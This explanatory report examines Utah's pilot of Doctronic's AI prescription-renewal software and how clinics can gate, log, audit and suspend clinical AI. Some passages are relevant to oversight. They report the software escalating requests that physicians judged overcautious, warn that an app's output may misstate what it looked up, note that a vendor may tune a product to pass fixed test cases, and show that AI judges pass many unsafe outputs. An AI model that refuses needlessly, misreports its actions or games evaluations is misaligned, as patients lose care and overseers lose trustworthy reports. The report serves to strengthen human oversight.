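Phase one has a human in the loop, and phases two and three have a human on the loop. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10 percent of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review every case in that phase. The agreement sets no deadline for these reviews, so a review could come too late to stop a patient from taking medication that was unsafe to renew.

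The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure before moving to the next phase, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no pass mark. Previously, the whole pilot could enter phase two after 250 filled prescriptions, according to the state's FAQ. Now each group of medicines needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own and the state's approval to advance. This prevents the state from relaxing control of blood thinners based on results for cholesterol pills. The FAQ does not define the groups. If they are the nine classes in the drug list, Doctronic will need at least 2,250 filled prescriptions before every class can advance.

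Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one in August 2026. Its first term ran until October, and the FAQ says the state would have to decide whether to extend it. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported on November 4 that Utah had kept the programme, but mentioned no move to phase two. Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* therefore described a plan as current practice when it said that Utah already let AI renew prescriptions without human oversight.

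### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare, the software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first physician to review these recommendations agreed with 91 percent. In the other 9 percent, the first physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered renewal appropriate in 97 percent of the recommended cases. The software escalated the remaining 28 percent of requests, and physicians judged 69 percent of these escalations appropriate and 31 percent overly cautious.

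For every 1,000 requests, these percentages imply the following:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Software recommends renewal, and the first physician agrees | 655 |
| Only the second physician agrees | 43 |
| Neither physician agrees | 22 |
| Software escalates, and the physician considers this appropriate | 193 |
| Software escalates, and the physician considers this overcautious | 87 |

Fierce Healthcare described a "small sample" but did not report the number of cases, which was probably much smaller. The 95 percent confidence interval for the first physician's agreement would be about 85 to 95 percent with 200 requests and about 78 to 97 percent with 50.

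After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk from disagreements between its software and its physicians as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that tested the system by attacking it had found potential vulnerabilities, though the state believed the safeguards greatly limited the danger to ordinary users. The state also said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it planned to measure most benefits in later phases.

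### Why agreement is not proof

Doctronic's physicians judged the renewals using the information the software had gathered. If a patient had facial swelling but the software did not ask about it, or she did not mention it, the physician would see a reassuring transcript and agree with the software. Both would be wrong, and the case would count as a success. To find such errors, someone has to talk to the patient again, read her full record or follow up on what happened to her.

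Another problem with the 97 percent figure is that a second physician reviewed a case only if the first had questioned it, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A second physician might also have questioned some of the 655 renewals that the first accepted. The 91 percent figure is therefore the fairer measure of how often a single physician agrees.

The reviewers also worked for the company whose product they were checking, and they knew what the software had recommended. Automation bias could have made them more likely to agree, even if nobody pressured them. None of the percentages measures whether patients stayed well.

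State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* argues, in slides for the medical board, that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who expects 100 percent agreement, since doctors often differ. But agreement doesn't prove that a decision was correct, because two doctors who read the same incomplete transcript can make the same mistake.

The slides also include plans for an independent evaluation and outside validation of Doctronic's data. Outsiders can check whether the company counted its cases correctly, and they have less reason to favour the product. But if they only reread the transcripts, they will miss the same facts as Doctronic's physicians. They could learn more by phoning a random sample of patients or comparing the software's information with records from the patients' own clinics.

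The state welcomes the software's caution, but Adam Oskowitz, a physician and co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the software to approve more requests. That might spare patients some of the 87 unnecessary escalations per 1,000 requests. Tuning would also change the software physicians had been testing, so Doctronic should measure the error rate again before the next phase.

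### The medical board's demand

In an April 20 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The board said it had learned about the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, because the dose may need changing, a side effect may have appeared, or the drug may have stopped working. Without this reassessment, patients could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave Straight Arrow News the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash. A clinician would have to work out whether the drug or something else was causing it.

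The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and argues that the board should have made its recommendation in a public meeting. The response says medical professionals reviewed the pilot before launch and prompted many changes. It mainly argues that the pilot already meets the standard of care because a physician reviews every renewal in phase one.

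That is a good reason not to stop phase one, but it does not answer the board's objection to the later phases, when nobody would reassess the patient before renewal. The state offered to share data on agreement and escalation with the board, and the two have since set up a joint working group. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

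The board describes how clinicians should renew prescriptions, but clinicians do not always do it that way. A busy doctor may approve a list of requests with little review of each one, as the state argued in May. The fair comparison is between the software and the renewals Utah patients actually receive, including late ones.

### Whether the software needs the patient's records

*Policy Memorandum*, which the state issued on May 6, considers whether Doctronic should have to retrieve a patient's full health record before renewing a drug. A Surescripts history shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed. A health record may also contain recent blood tests, blood-pressure readings, a new pregnancy, or a note that a doctor wants to stop the drug. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) sets out three options:

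| Option | Requirement |
|---|---|
| A | Retrieve the record, or have the patient attend a free telehealth visit, before the software can renew |
| B | Recommend retrieving the record or booking a visit, and record the reason if the patient declines |
| C | No new requirement |

The state recommended option B. It estimated that 22.1 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and was concerned that option A would exclude many of the people most likely to benefit. It also noted that a Utah pharmacist can already dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without getting the prescriber's authorisation or seeing a full record.

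The comparison with pharmacists is only partly convincing. An emergency refill covers a patient until she can reach a prescriber, whereas Doctronic can take the prescriber's place for several renewals. By the memorandum's own account, up-to-date records matter most in long-term illness, and a pharmacist may know the patient.

The state's other argument for option B is that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which records matter most. Yet the same memorandum calls for current laboratory results before Doctronic renews the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, and for a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic. It also proposes physician visits for patients on these drugs or on long-term prednisone, and a ban on autonomous renewal of short steroid courses. These safeguards are sensible, but they show that the list includes drugs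 for which a prescription history is not enough.

A middle course would require records only for drugs that need them. The patient on lisinopril would have to supply recent potassium and kidney test results, while a patient renewing an antihistamine would not. This would exclude fewer people than option A and protect the patients at greatest risk better than option B.

### Whether AI can lawfully prescribe

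Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes the pilot as a significant departure from the way states usually regulate medical practice. Utah can do this under its own law, but federal law still applies under its agreement, and two federal questions remain.

One question is who issues the prescription. Under the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the prescription of a practitioner licensed by law to administer it. Utah addresses this by putting a licensed physician's name on every renewal, which the physician approves either directly or through a protocol set for the software. In phase one, a physician makes the decision, so the requirement poses little difficulty. In phases two and three, the named physician may know nothing about the patient until the pharmacy has the order, and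 a court would have to decide whether writing a protocol amounts to prescribing for everyone the software accepts. The sponsor of the Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, evidently thought the present law needed clarifying. The bill would allow AI to qualify as a prescribing practitioner if the state authorised it and the FDA had authorised the product.

The other question is whether the software is a medical device. The exemption for decision support covers recommendations to a health professional who can review their basis. Phase one might fit that description. Once the software issues the renewal itself, it is no longer only advising a professional, so it is probably a device. The state says in its FAQ that the pilots do not interfere with the FDA's authority. According to The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, a summary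 of Associated Press reporting, the FDA has said that it has authorised no AI chatbot but intends to take a restrained approach. That makes federal action against the pilot unlikely for now, though it does not authorise the pilot.

In October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). August AI will renew existing prescriptions, Expect Fitness will plan pelvic-floor physical therapy, and Nolla Health will go further than Doctronic by starting new treatments, for mild to moderate acne. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that Intermountain and University of Utah Health have also signed on.

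The state has tightened its conditions at the same time. In the first stage of pilots like Nolla's, two independent physicians must approve each prescription. To advance, the software must agree with physicians at least 95 percent of the time and catch every condition that should make it stop. A severe adverse event returns the pilot to full review. Doctronic would meet the 95 percent threshold on the 97 percent figure but not on its first reviewers' 91 percent, so a pilot's agreement needs to specify which figure counts.

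### What a gate of 250 patients can show

A gate is a test that the software must pass before it gets more authority. Suppose it causes a serious harm with probability p in each renewal, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no harm in n renewals is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the upper 95 percent confidence limit after n renewals without harm, set this chance equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

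n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n, the approximation used earlier. After 250 patients with no serious event, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 percent, or about one in 83. After 1,250 such patients, the limit is 0.24 percent, or about one in 417.

Even these limits are too favourable to the software. In phase one, a physician can stop a dangerous renewal, so the absence of harm reflects the software and the physician together. Only phase two, with 1,000 patients, shows what happens when the software acts first, and the limit for those patients is 0.3 percent. The limits also hold only if someone notices every harm. If the company hears about only half, the limits double. The state now counts prescriptions, and several prescriptions for the same patient provide less evidence than the same number for different patients.

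Suppose the harm is a hospital admission for dangerously high potassium, and a clinic expects one such admission per 2,000 renewals under ordinary care. The clinic wants to know that the app is no worse. The table gives the chance that the app would complete each number of renewals without a case.

| True rate of harm | 250 renewals | 1,250 renewals | 6,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 29% | 0.2% | Almost 0 |
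| 1 in 500 | 61% | 8% | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 88% | 54% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 88% | 55% |

An app that caused the harm ten times as often as ordinary care would still have a 29 percent chance of showing no cases after 250 renewals. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 2,000, the clinic needs about 6,000 renewals without a case. But a gate that allows no cases would also fail many good products. An app with a rate of one in 10,000, five times safer than required, would pass only 55 percent of the time. The clinic can make the gate fairer by running a longer trial and allowing a case or two. That app would pass 75 percent of the time if the gate allowed at most one case in about 9,500 renewals, and 87 percent of the time if it allowed at most two in about 12,600. The clinic has to choose the limit before the trial starts, or it will be tempted to change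 it after a bad result.

### Designing a better gate

While physicians still approve every renewal, the clinic can count the AI's unsafe recommendations, which is a better start than waiting for patients to be harmed. Unsafe recommendations are more common than the harms they cause. If one unsafe renewal in ten would lead to the hospital admission, a harm rate of one in 2,000 corresponds to an unsafe-renewal rate of one in 200. By the same formula, the clinic needs to review 600 cases without finding an unsafe recommendation. If its reviewers catch only 40 percent of unsafe recommendations, as in the earlier example, it needs 1,500 such cases.

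The clinic could then hand over the decision as follows:

1. **Test the dangerous cases first.** Have actors or staff pose as patients with facial swelling, a new kidney problem or a newly prescribed interacting drug. Ordinary requests contain too few of these cases to show whether the app catches them.
2. **Require approval for at least 1,500 renewals.** Have a clinician who has not seen the app's recommendation interview a random sample of the patients again and read their records.
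3. **Let the app act first, with same-day review.** Continue for at least 6,000 renewals. Contact patients after 30 and 90 days, and check for hospital admissions.
4. **Reduce the review only if the results meet the limit set in advance.** A smaller sample can then take over from review of every case.

The clinic should count each group of drugs separately, or combine only those with similar risks. After one serious harm, it should return the group to prior approval while it investigates, even if the limit allows for one. It should also restart the count after a significant change to the software.

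At 50 renewals a week, the plan's third step alone would take 120 weeks, longer than the original 12-month term of Utah's agreement. A small pilot may therefore never justify autonomy for a drug that can cause rare but serious harm. The state could pool results from several clinics or keep the approval requirement for that drug.

A lower standard is reasonable when the worst likely result is mild. Nolla's physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 afterwards, according to HealthDay. If none of the 500 patients had a serious event, the upper limit on the rate of serious events would be 0.6 percent, which would be far too high for a blood thinner. But the eight acne medicines in the pilot are creams and gels, and their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

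### Devices that already act without a clinician

Some medical software already gives results without a clinician reading the case. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes. A staff member photographs the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months.

Before authorisation, the developer tested the software on 900 people at ten primary care sites. An independent reading centre used more detailed images than the software received to establish who had the disease. Among the 819 people whose results the researchers could analyse, the software detected 173 of 198 cases of more than mild disease (87 percent) and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 people (90 percent). Both results exceeded targets the researchers had set in advance.

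The software missed about one in eight cases of diabetic retinopathy. That is less alarming than it would be in an app that checks for facial swelling, because retinopathy usually develops slowly, the patient is due another test in a year, and many people with diabetes were not having their eyes examined at all. The software also poses less risk because it does not treat anyone.

Skin-lesion triage is riskier, because a missed melanoma can spread before anyone looks again. In some English hospitals, software called DERM analyses magnified photographs of suspicious moles and can discharge patients without a dermatologist's opinion if their moles look harmless. In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the National Health Service, recommended using DERM for three years while hospitals collect more evidence, including on how well it works on black and brown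 skin. Here too, researchers can check the software against an independent answer, such as a biopsy or a specialist's diagnosis.

Doctronic's proposal to Utah relied on weaker evidence, a company study of 500 telehealth visits for urgent care rather than prescription renewals. The software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 percent. Both figures measure agreement with clinicians, not whether the clinicians were right. Experts reviewed the cases in which the diagnoses differed and judged the software's performance superior in 36.1 percent of them.

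Researchers could check the software's renewal decisions against those of an independent clinician, though this would be less definitive than checking a diagnosis with a biopsy. The clinician would interview each patient without seeing the software's conversation, read the full record, order any overdue blood tests and then decide whether to renew. This would expose facts that the software had failed to collect, which the pilot's present reviews cannot do. At 20 minutes a patient, 300 patients would take 100 hours of clinicians' time.

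## Monitoring the tool and its reviewers after launch

A renewal app can become less safe after it passes every gate. The developer may replace its language model, the clinic may take on different patients, and the physicians who check renewals may read less closely after months without finding a mistake. A clinic cannot assume that the developer will notice. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9 percent of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after launch.

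### What to log

The patient on lisinopril might go to hospital with dangerously high potassium three weeks after the app recommended a renewal and a physician approved it. The physician would not remember one approval among hundreds, and running the app again might give a different answer. Investigators could reconstruct the decision only if the clinic had kept the right records at the time.

| Record | What to keep | What it might reveal |
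|---|---|---|
| Input | The patient's answers, and the blood results and medication list that the app retrieved, with their dates | The potassium result was 14 months old |
| Version | The model, its instructions, the safety rules and any reference documents | The developer had changed a rule two days earlier |
| Output | The recommendation as the app first wrote it, and the steps that led to it | The app recorded her ibuprofen but did not act on it |
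| What the reviewer saw | The content and layout of the screen | The ibuprofen was at the bottom of a page that the physician never scrolled down |
| Time spent | When the physician opened the case and when they decided | The physician approved it after four seconds |
| Edits | The text before and after each change, and the reason | The physician cut the supply from 90 days to 30 but ordered no blood test |
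| Final action | What reached the pharmacy, and when | She had collected the tablets before anyone queried the renewal |

A product's name does not identify the version, because a vendor can update the underlying model without renaming the product. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) point this out about software that grades other clinical AI, in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, but it is also true of scribes and renewal apps.

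The log should record the app's intermediate steps, because the app can reach a sound conclusion after an unsafe step. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) counts the unsafe intermediate decisions behind acceptable final diagnoses. An app might skip the identity check and still renew the right drug for the right person. If the log contains only the final renewal, the clinic will not learn about skipped checks until one harms someone. The log should also contain what the medical record system returned, because the app's output may misstate what it looked up.

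These logs hold sensitive information about patients and how staff work, so the clinic should restrict who can read them and decide when to delete them. The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short, since a stroke wrongly entered in a patient's history can mislead a prescriber years later.

### How long it takes to catch an error

Logs reveal nothing until someone reads them, and a clinic can rarely afford to read them all. Suppose that harmful errors occur in 0.5 percent of cases, the clinic reviews a random 10 percent of cases, and reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors in the cases they read. If e is the error rate, s the share of cases sampled and d the share of errors caught, the chance that any one case leads to a detected error is:

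e × s × d = 0.005 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.0003

The average number of cases up to the first detection is 1 divided by this chance, or about 3,300. A clinic with 100 cases a day would take almost seven working weeks to see that many. By then about 17 harmful errors would have occurred, and reviewers would have found one. Half of clinics in this position would catch their first error within about 2,300 cases, but by chance one in 20 would still have found nothing after 10,000.

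| Change | Cases sampled | Errors caught | Cases to first detection | Harmful errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 60% | 3,333 | 17 |
| Double the sample | 20% | 60% | 1,667 | 8 |
| Improve the reviewers | 10% | 90% | 2,222 | 11 |
| Do both | 20% | 90% | 1,111 | 6 |
| Double the sample without adding time | 20% | 30% | 3,333 | 17 |

Doubling the sample halves the delay, whereas even perfect reviewers could shorten it only to 2,000 cases. But a doubled sample takes twice as many hours to review. In the last row, the same reviewers read twice as many cases in the same time but catch half as many errors in each, so the delay is no shorter.

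A single error does not show that a tool has become worse, because the clinic may have accepted an error rate of 0.5 percent at launch. A cumulative-sum chart, a method that hospitals have used to monitor surgeons' results, can reveal a slow decline. In a simple version, the clinic adds each month's errors to a running total, subtracts the number it expected, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. If it expects two errors a month and finds 3, 4, 3 and 4, the total climbs to 1, 3, 4 and 6. An alarm set at 5 would sound in the fourth month, although no single month looks alarming. Full versions also subtract an allowance for chance and adjust for how ill the patients were.

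### Why a clinic needs random and targeted samples

When failures are common, a small random sample is likely to include one. In a calculation from *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which concerns audits of research rather than patient care, 17 audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of the work is faulty. If harmful errors occur in 0.5 percent of cases, by the same calculation a 99 percent chance of finding one requires about 920 reviews, or about 1,530 if reviewers catch only 60 percent of the errors they see. That workload may lead reviewers to check only where errors seem likely, such as renewals for patients with kidney disease or notes from noisy visits.

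Suppose the clinic can review 100 of every 1,000 cases. It marks 100 cases as high-risk, and these contain half of the harmful errors.

| Cases reviewed in every 1,000 | Cases to first detection | Cases to first detection among ordinary patients |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 3,333 | 6,667 |
| All 100 high-risk cases | 667 | Never |
| 50 high-risk, and 50 at random from the rest | 1,200 | 12,000 |

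Reviewers find the first error five times sooner with the targeted sample than with the random one. But the targeted sample depends on what the clinic considers risky, so reviewers would never learn that an update had caused the app to make more errors with healthy patients. Abou Mrad and colleagues make a similar argument about software that refers doubtful cases to clinicians, which cannot refer a failure it does not detect. The mixed sample is somewhat slower than the targeted one, but it gives reviewers a chance of eventually finding a problem that nobody expected.

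A clinic also needs random selection to estimate its overall error rate, because errors among high-risk patients are a poor guide to errors among everyone else. To combine the two halves of the mixed sample, it can weight each case by the inverse of its chance of selection, as *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* does. In this sample, each high-risk case would have a weight of 2 and each ordinary case a weight of 18.

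Auditors can also use early results to choose which cases to check next. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) tested this approach on software that extracts social information, such as a patient's housing situation, from clinical notes. The software agreed with human readers 88 percent of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58 to 100 percent across categories. The adaptive audit sampled more from the weak categories and needed fewer samples to show that accuracy was too low. The mistakes in this test were frequent, however, and an adaptive audit would have much less information to guide its sampling if only one case in 200 contained an error.

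### Using AI to audit AI

Having a language model read every case can also shorten the delay. Abou Mrad and colleagues call such a model an AI judge. They note that one vendor's scribe alone drafts notes for more than a million visits a week, far more than clinicians could check.

These judges often miss omissions, which is a serious weakness because omissions are the most common error in notes. In research that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, eight designs of AI judge detected added or altered facts well, but were little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. Having the judge check each fact in the transcript against the note partly fixed this. In another study, judges asked for a pass or fail passed 89 to 100 percent of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. Many of the studies the article cites are preprints, and one of its authors co-founded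 a company that works on clinical AI autonomy.

Using several judges helps only modestly. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes an experiment with deliberate errors in a simulated medical record. Combining six judges raised a measure of their ability to separate correct from unsafe actions only from 0.81 to 0.85, and their errors largely overlapped. Fixed rules helped find missing steps and mismatches between what the software reported and what it did.

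A high agreement rate can hide all this. If clinicians find 5 of 100 notes unsafe and the judge passes all 100, it agrees with them on 95 percent of the notes but misses every unsafe one. A clinic can use a judge to choose cases for the targeted sample, but clinicians still have to read a random sample of the cases the judge passed, without seeing its verdict.

### Testing the reviewers

The delay calculation assumed that reviewers catch 60 percent of errors. A clinic can measure its own figure by planting errors in a reviewer's normal queue, such as a draft that lists lisinopril 20 mg when the patient takes 10 mg. The system keeps the altered case from reaching the record or the pharmacy whatever the reviewer does, and the screen reveals the error as soon as the reviewer decides. Airport security uses a similar method, adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

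A clinic should plant errors far less often than Biro and colleagues did in their simulation of patient messages, because frequent errors would make reviewers unusually alert. With so few planted errors, it is hard to judge individual reviewers. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the measured rate is 60 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 36 to 81 percent. Pooling 200 planted errors across ten similar reviewers would narrow the interval to about 53 to 67 percent, so the results are better for estimating a team's performance than for ranking its members. The clinic should tell reviewers that it plants errors. If it punishes every miss, staff will probably look for the planted errors instead of the real ones.

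Approval times can show that a review did not happen, since nobody reads a 400-word note in eight seconds. A long time proves little, because the physician may have taken a phone call with the note open. If the clinic sets a minimum time, reviewers can meet it by leaving the window open. It is better to look for impossibly fast approvals and ask why they occur, since the schedule may leave no time for checking.

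An override rate alone does not show why clinicians reject alerts. Penda also silently recorded alerts for clinicians without the tool, so the two groups can be compared. If the number of unresolved alerts falls in both groups, the software or the patients have probably changed. If it falls only among clinicians who see the alerts, those clinicians have probably changed their behaviour.

A clinic also needs second readings to measure how often a reviewer wrongly changes a correct output, because planted errors do not show this. In a second reading, another clinician judges the case without knowing what the AI recommended or what the first reviewer decided. The second reader should also see cases in which the first reviewer agreed with the AI, which the second physicians in Utah's pilot did not. Experts disagree with one another, so the clinic should decide in advance how it will settle disagreements.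 In an audit of 124 urology consultations that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, three academic urologists reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings mattered.

Second readings can also test whether reviewers and software make the same mistakes. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends recording the clinician's own diagnosis and plan before showing them the AI's, then counting the cases in which both are wrong. If a clinician is wrong in 10 percent of cases and the AI in 5 percent, independent errors would coincide in 0.5 percent. A noticeably higher figure means the clinician is a weaker safeguard than the separate error rates suggest. The article's example limit is 1.2 times the expected figure, but showing that a tool is below that limit takes a very large audit. At the article's example error rates, a clinician and an AI whose errors were independent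 would pass in 3 percent of audits with 1,000 cases and 60 percent of those with 20,000.

### What a falling edit rate means

Clinicians usually edit fewer drafts over time. This could equally mean that the scribe has improved, as a vendor may claim, or that clinicians have stopped reading the drafts. In the illustration below, the number of corrections is the same in both cases.

| Per 1,000 drafts | January | June, if drafts improved | June, if attention fell |
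|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a significant error | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Errors that clinicians corrected | 150 | 75 | 75 |
| Signed notes with an error | 50 | 25 | 125 |

A clinic that tracks only corrections sees them fall from 150 to 75 in both cases, but its records contain half as many errors as before in one case and two and a half times as many in the other.

To tell which has happened, the clinic can have independent readers compare a random sample of unedited drafts with recordings of the visits. If the drafts contain as many errors as they did in January, they have not improved. The clinic can also check what share of planted errors clinicians catch, which should hold steady if they are still paying attention. Finally, it can track how long clinicians spend on notes they leave unchanged, since a better draft takes less time to edit but just as long to read. If that time has fallen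 from 90 seconds to 15, they are probably reading less of each note.

Clinics can evaluate AI drafts of patient messages without relying on edits. Dartmouth researchers built a tool that compares AI-written replies with real responses, and analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their physicians. A clinic that copies this method should use replies that physicians wrote without an AI draft, because drafts sent unread would match the replies exactly and make the software look perfect.

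Both explanations can be true at once, and there are others. Clinicians may have learned to say their findings aloud, or stopped changing "pain" to "myalgia". Counting corrections to doses, diagnoses and plans separately from style changes removes some of this confusion.

### Loss of skill

Clinicians who rely on a tool may become worse at the work it does for them, and then worse at catching its mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

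In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres introduced AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers told The Hospitalist that the decline appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors.

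The study was not randomised, so something other than skill may explain the result. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the later group contained fewer women and that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The decline persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so doctors may have been more hurried. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

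A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used detection software, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
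|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the increase among less experienced doctors while they were using the software. They do not seem to have lost skill, but there is no clear sign that they learned from it.

The Norwegian trial did not exactly replicate the Polish study. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using the software, but that would not help a hospital that plans to keep it. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a loss, as the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points. Pedersen and colleagues also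 mention a study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline over three years, though the doctors may have been improving with practice during that time.

The evidence therefore supports watching for a loss of skill more than assuming one. Even if the Polish result is right, patients may be better off with the software while it works. A pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials, which Zhou cites, found adenomas in 44.7 percent of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7 percent without it.

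Trainees who learn with AI may never acquire the skill of detecting adenomas without it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, an analysis of five trials, found that AI raised detection while it was in use. The paper identifies AI's effect on later unaided performance as the priority question for research.

A hospital can measure how well its clinicians perform without a tool before introducing it and again at intervals. It would need about 820 colonoscopies in each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, so the results would describe a department rather than a single doctor. If the software helps patients, those seen while it is switched off for a measurement lose that help. For tasks such as reading images or checking prescriptions, the hospital can instead test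 clinicians on old cases with known answers.

### When to test again

*With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the AMA adopted a policy to press for audits of AI used in "clinical review" at least once a year and whenever there is a material change to the model, its training data or the relevant clinical guidelines. *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (Physicians Practice, 2026) places this policy among the AMA's measures on insurers' AI. The policy does not cover scribes or renewal apps, and it commits the AMA to lobby for audits but does not require anyone to carry them out. But changes to the model, training data or guidelines can make any clinical tool less accurate, so a clinic could reasonably adopt the same audit schedule for all its tools.

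In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems, companies and patient organisations, published broader guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It recommends checking tools that inform or drive clinical decisions more often than those that help with paperwork. It also advises hospitals to settle in the purchase contract who will monitor the tool, and to make sure the vendor tells them about updates that may call for an unplanned check. Otherwise, staff may not learn that the model has changed until they notice a strange note.

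| Change | What to test | An easy mistake |
|---|---|---|
| New model, instructions or safety rules | Saved cases, including every serious past failure, and then a sample of new cases | Assuming that a better model is better at everything |
| New clinic, language or group of patients | Enough cases from the new group to judge it separately | Relying on an average dominated by the old group |
| Changed guideline | Cases in which the right answer has changed | Scoring the tool against the old answers |
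| A year without any of these | A new random sample | Reusing only the saved cases |

Rerunning saved cases quickly shows whether an old fault has come back and makes versions easy to compare. But as Abou Mrad and colleagues warn, fixed cases cannot show how well software handles current patients. A developer that has seen the cases may also have tuned the product to pass them.

A small clinic, such as a practice with three doctors, cannot review hundreds of cases after every update. It could ask the vendor for test results on similar patients, share the work with neighbouring practices, or delay updates until a larger hospital has tried them. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (JAMA, 2026) notes that it is still unclear who is responsible for validating these models in the United States.

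### When to suspend a tool

Neither the AMA's audit policy nor the Joint Commission's guidance gives an error rate at which a hospital should stop using a tool, so each hospital has to choose its own. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend setting criteria in advance for reversing a deployment. They would start a review after a report of serious harm, the return of a known failure, or an alarm on a monitoring chart.

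The clinic can match its response to the problem. If a scribe starts to confuse the doses of one drug, clinicians can dictate that drug by hand until the developer fixes the fault. If the renewal app's audit chart triggers an alarm, the clinic can return to approving every renewal in advance. It should stop the app altogether if a patient is seriously harmed and nobody yet knows whether the app caused it, or if the logs have failed and nobody can reconstruct the app's decisions. Someone on duty must have the authority to stop it without waiting for a committee.

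Suspending a tool also has risks. Switching off a drug-interaction alert removes a protection that doctors may depend on, and switching off the renewal app sends its requests back to a clinic that may no longer have staff to handle them. The clinic should therefore test its fallback before launch and periodically afterward, for example by running one day a quarter without the tool. Such a day would also show how much skill the staff have kept.

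### Where to report incidents

Staff should report errors and near misses through the hospital's ordinary incident system, which should include a field for recording whether AI was involved. Without that field, a wrong dose in an AI-drafted note will be recorded as the signing doctor's medication error, and nobody will think to check the AI scribe.

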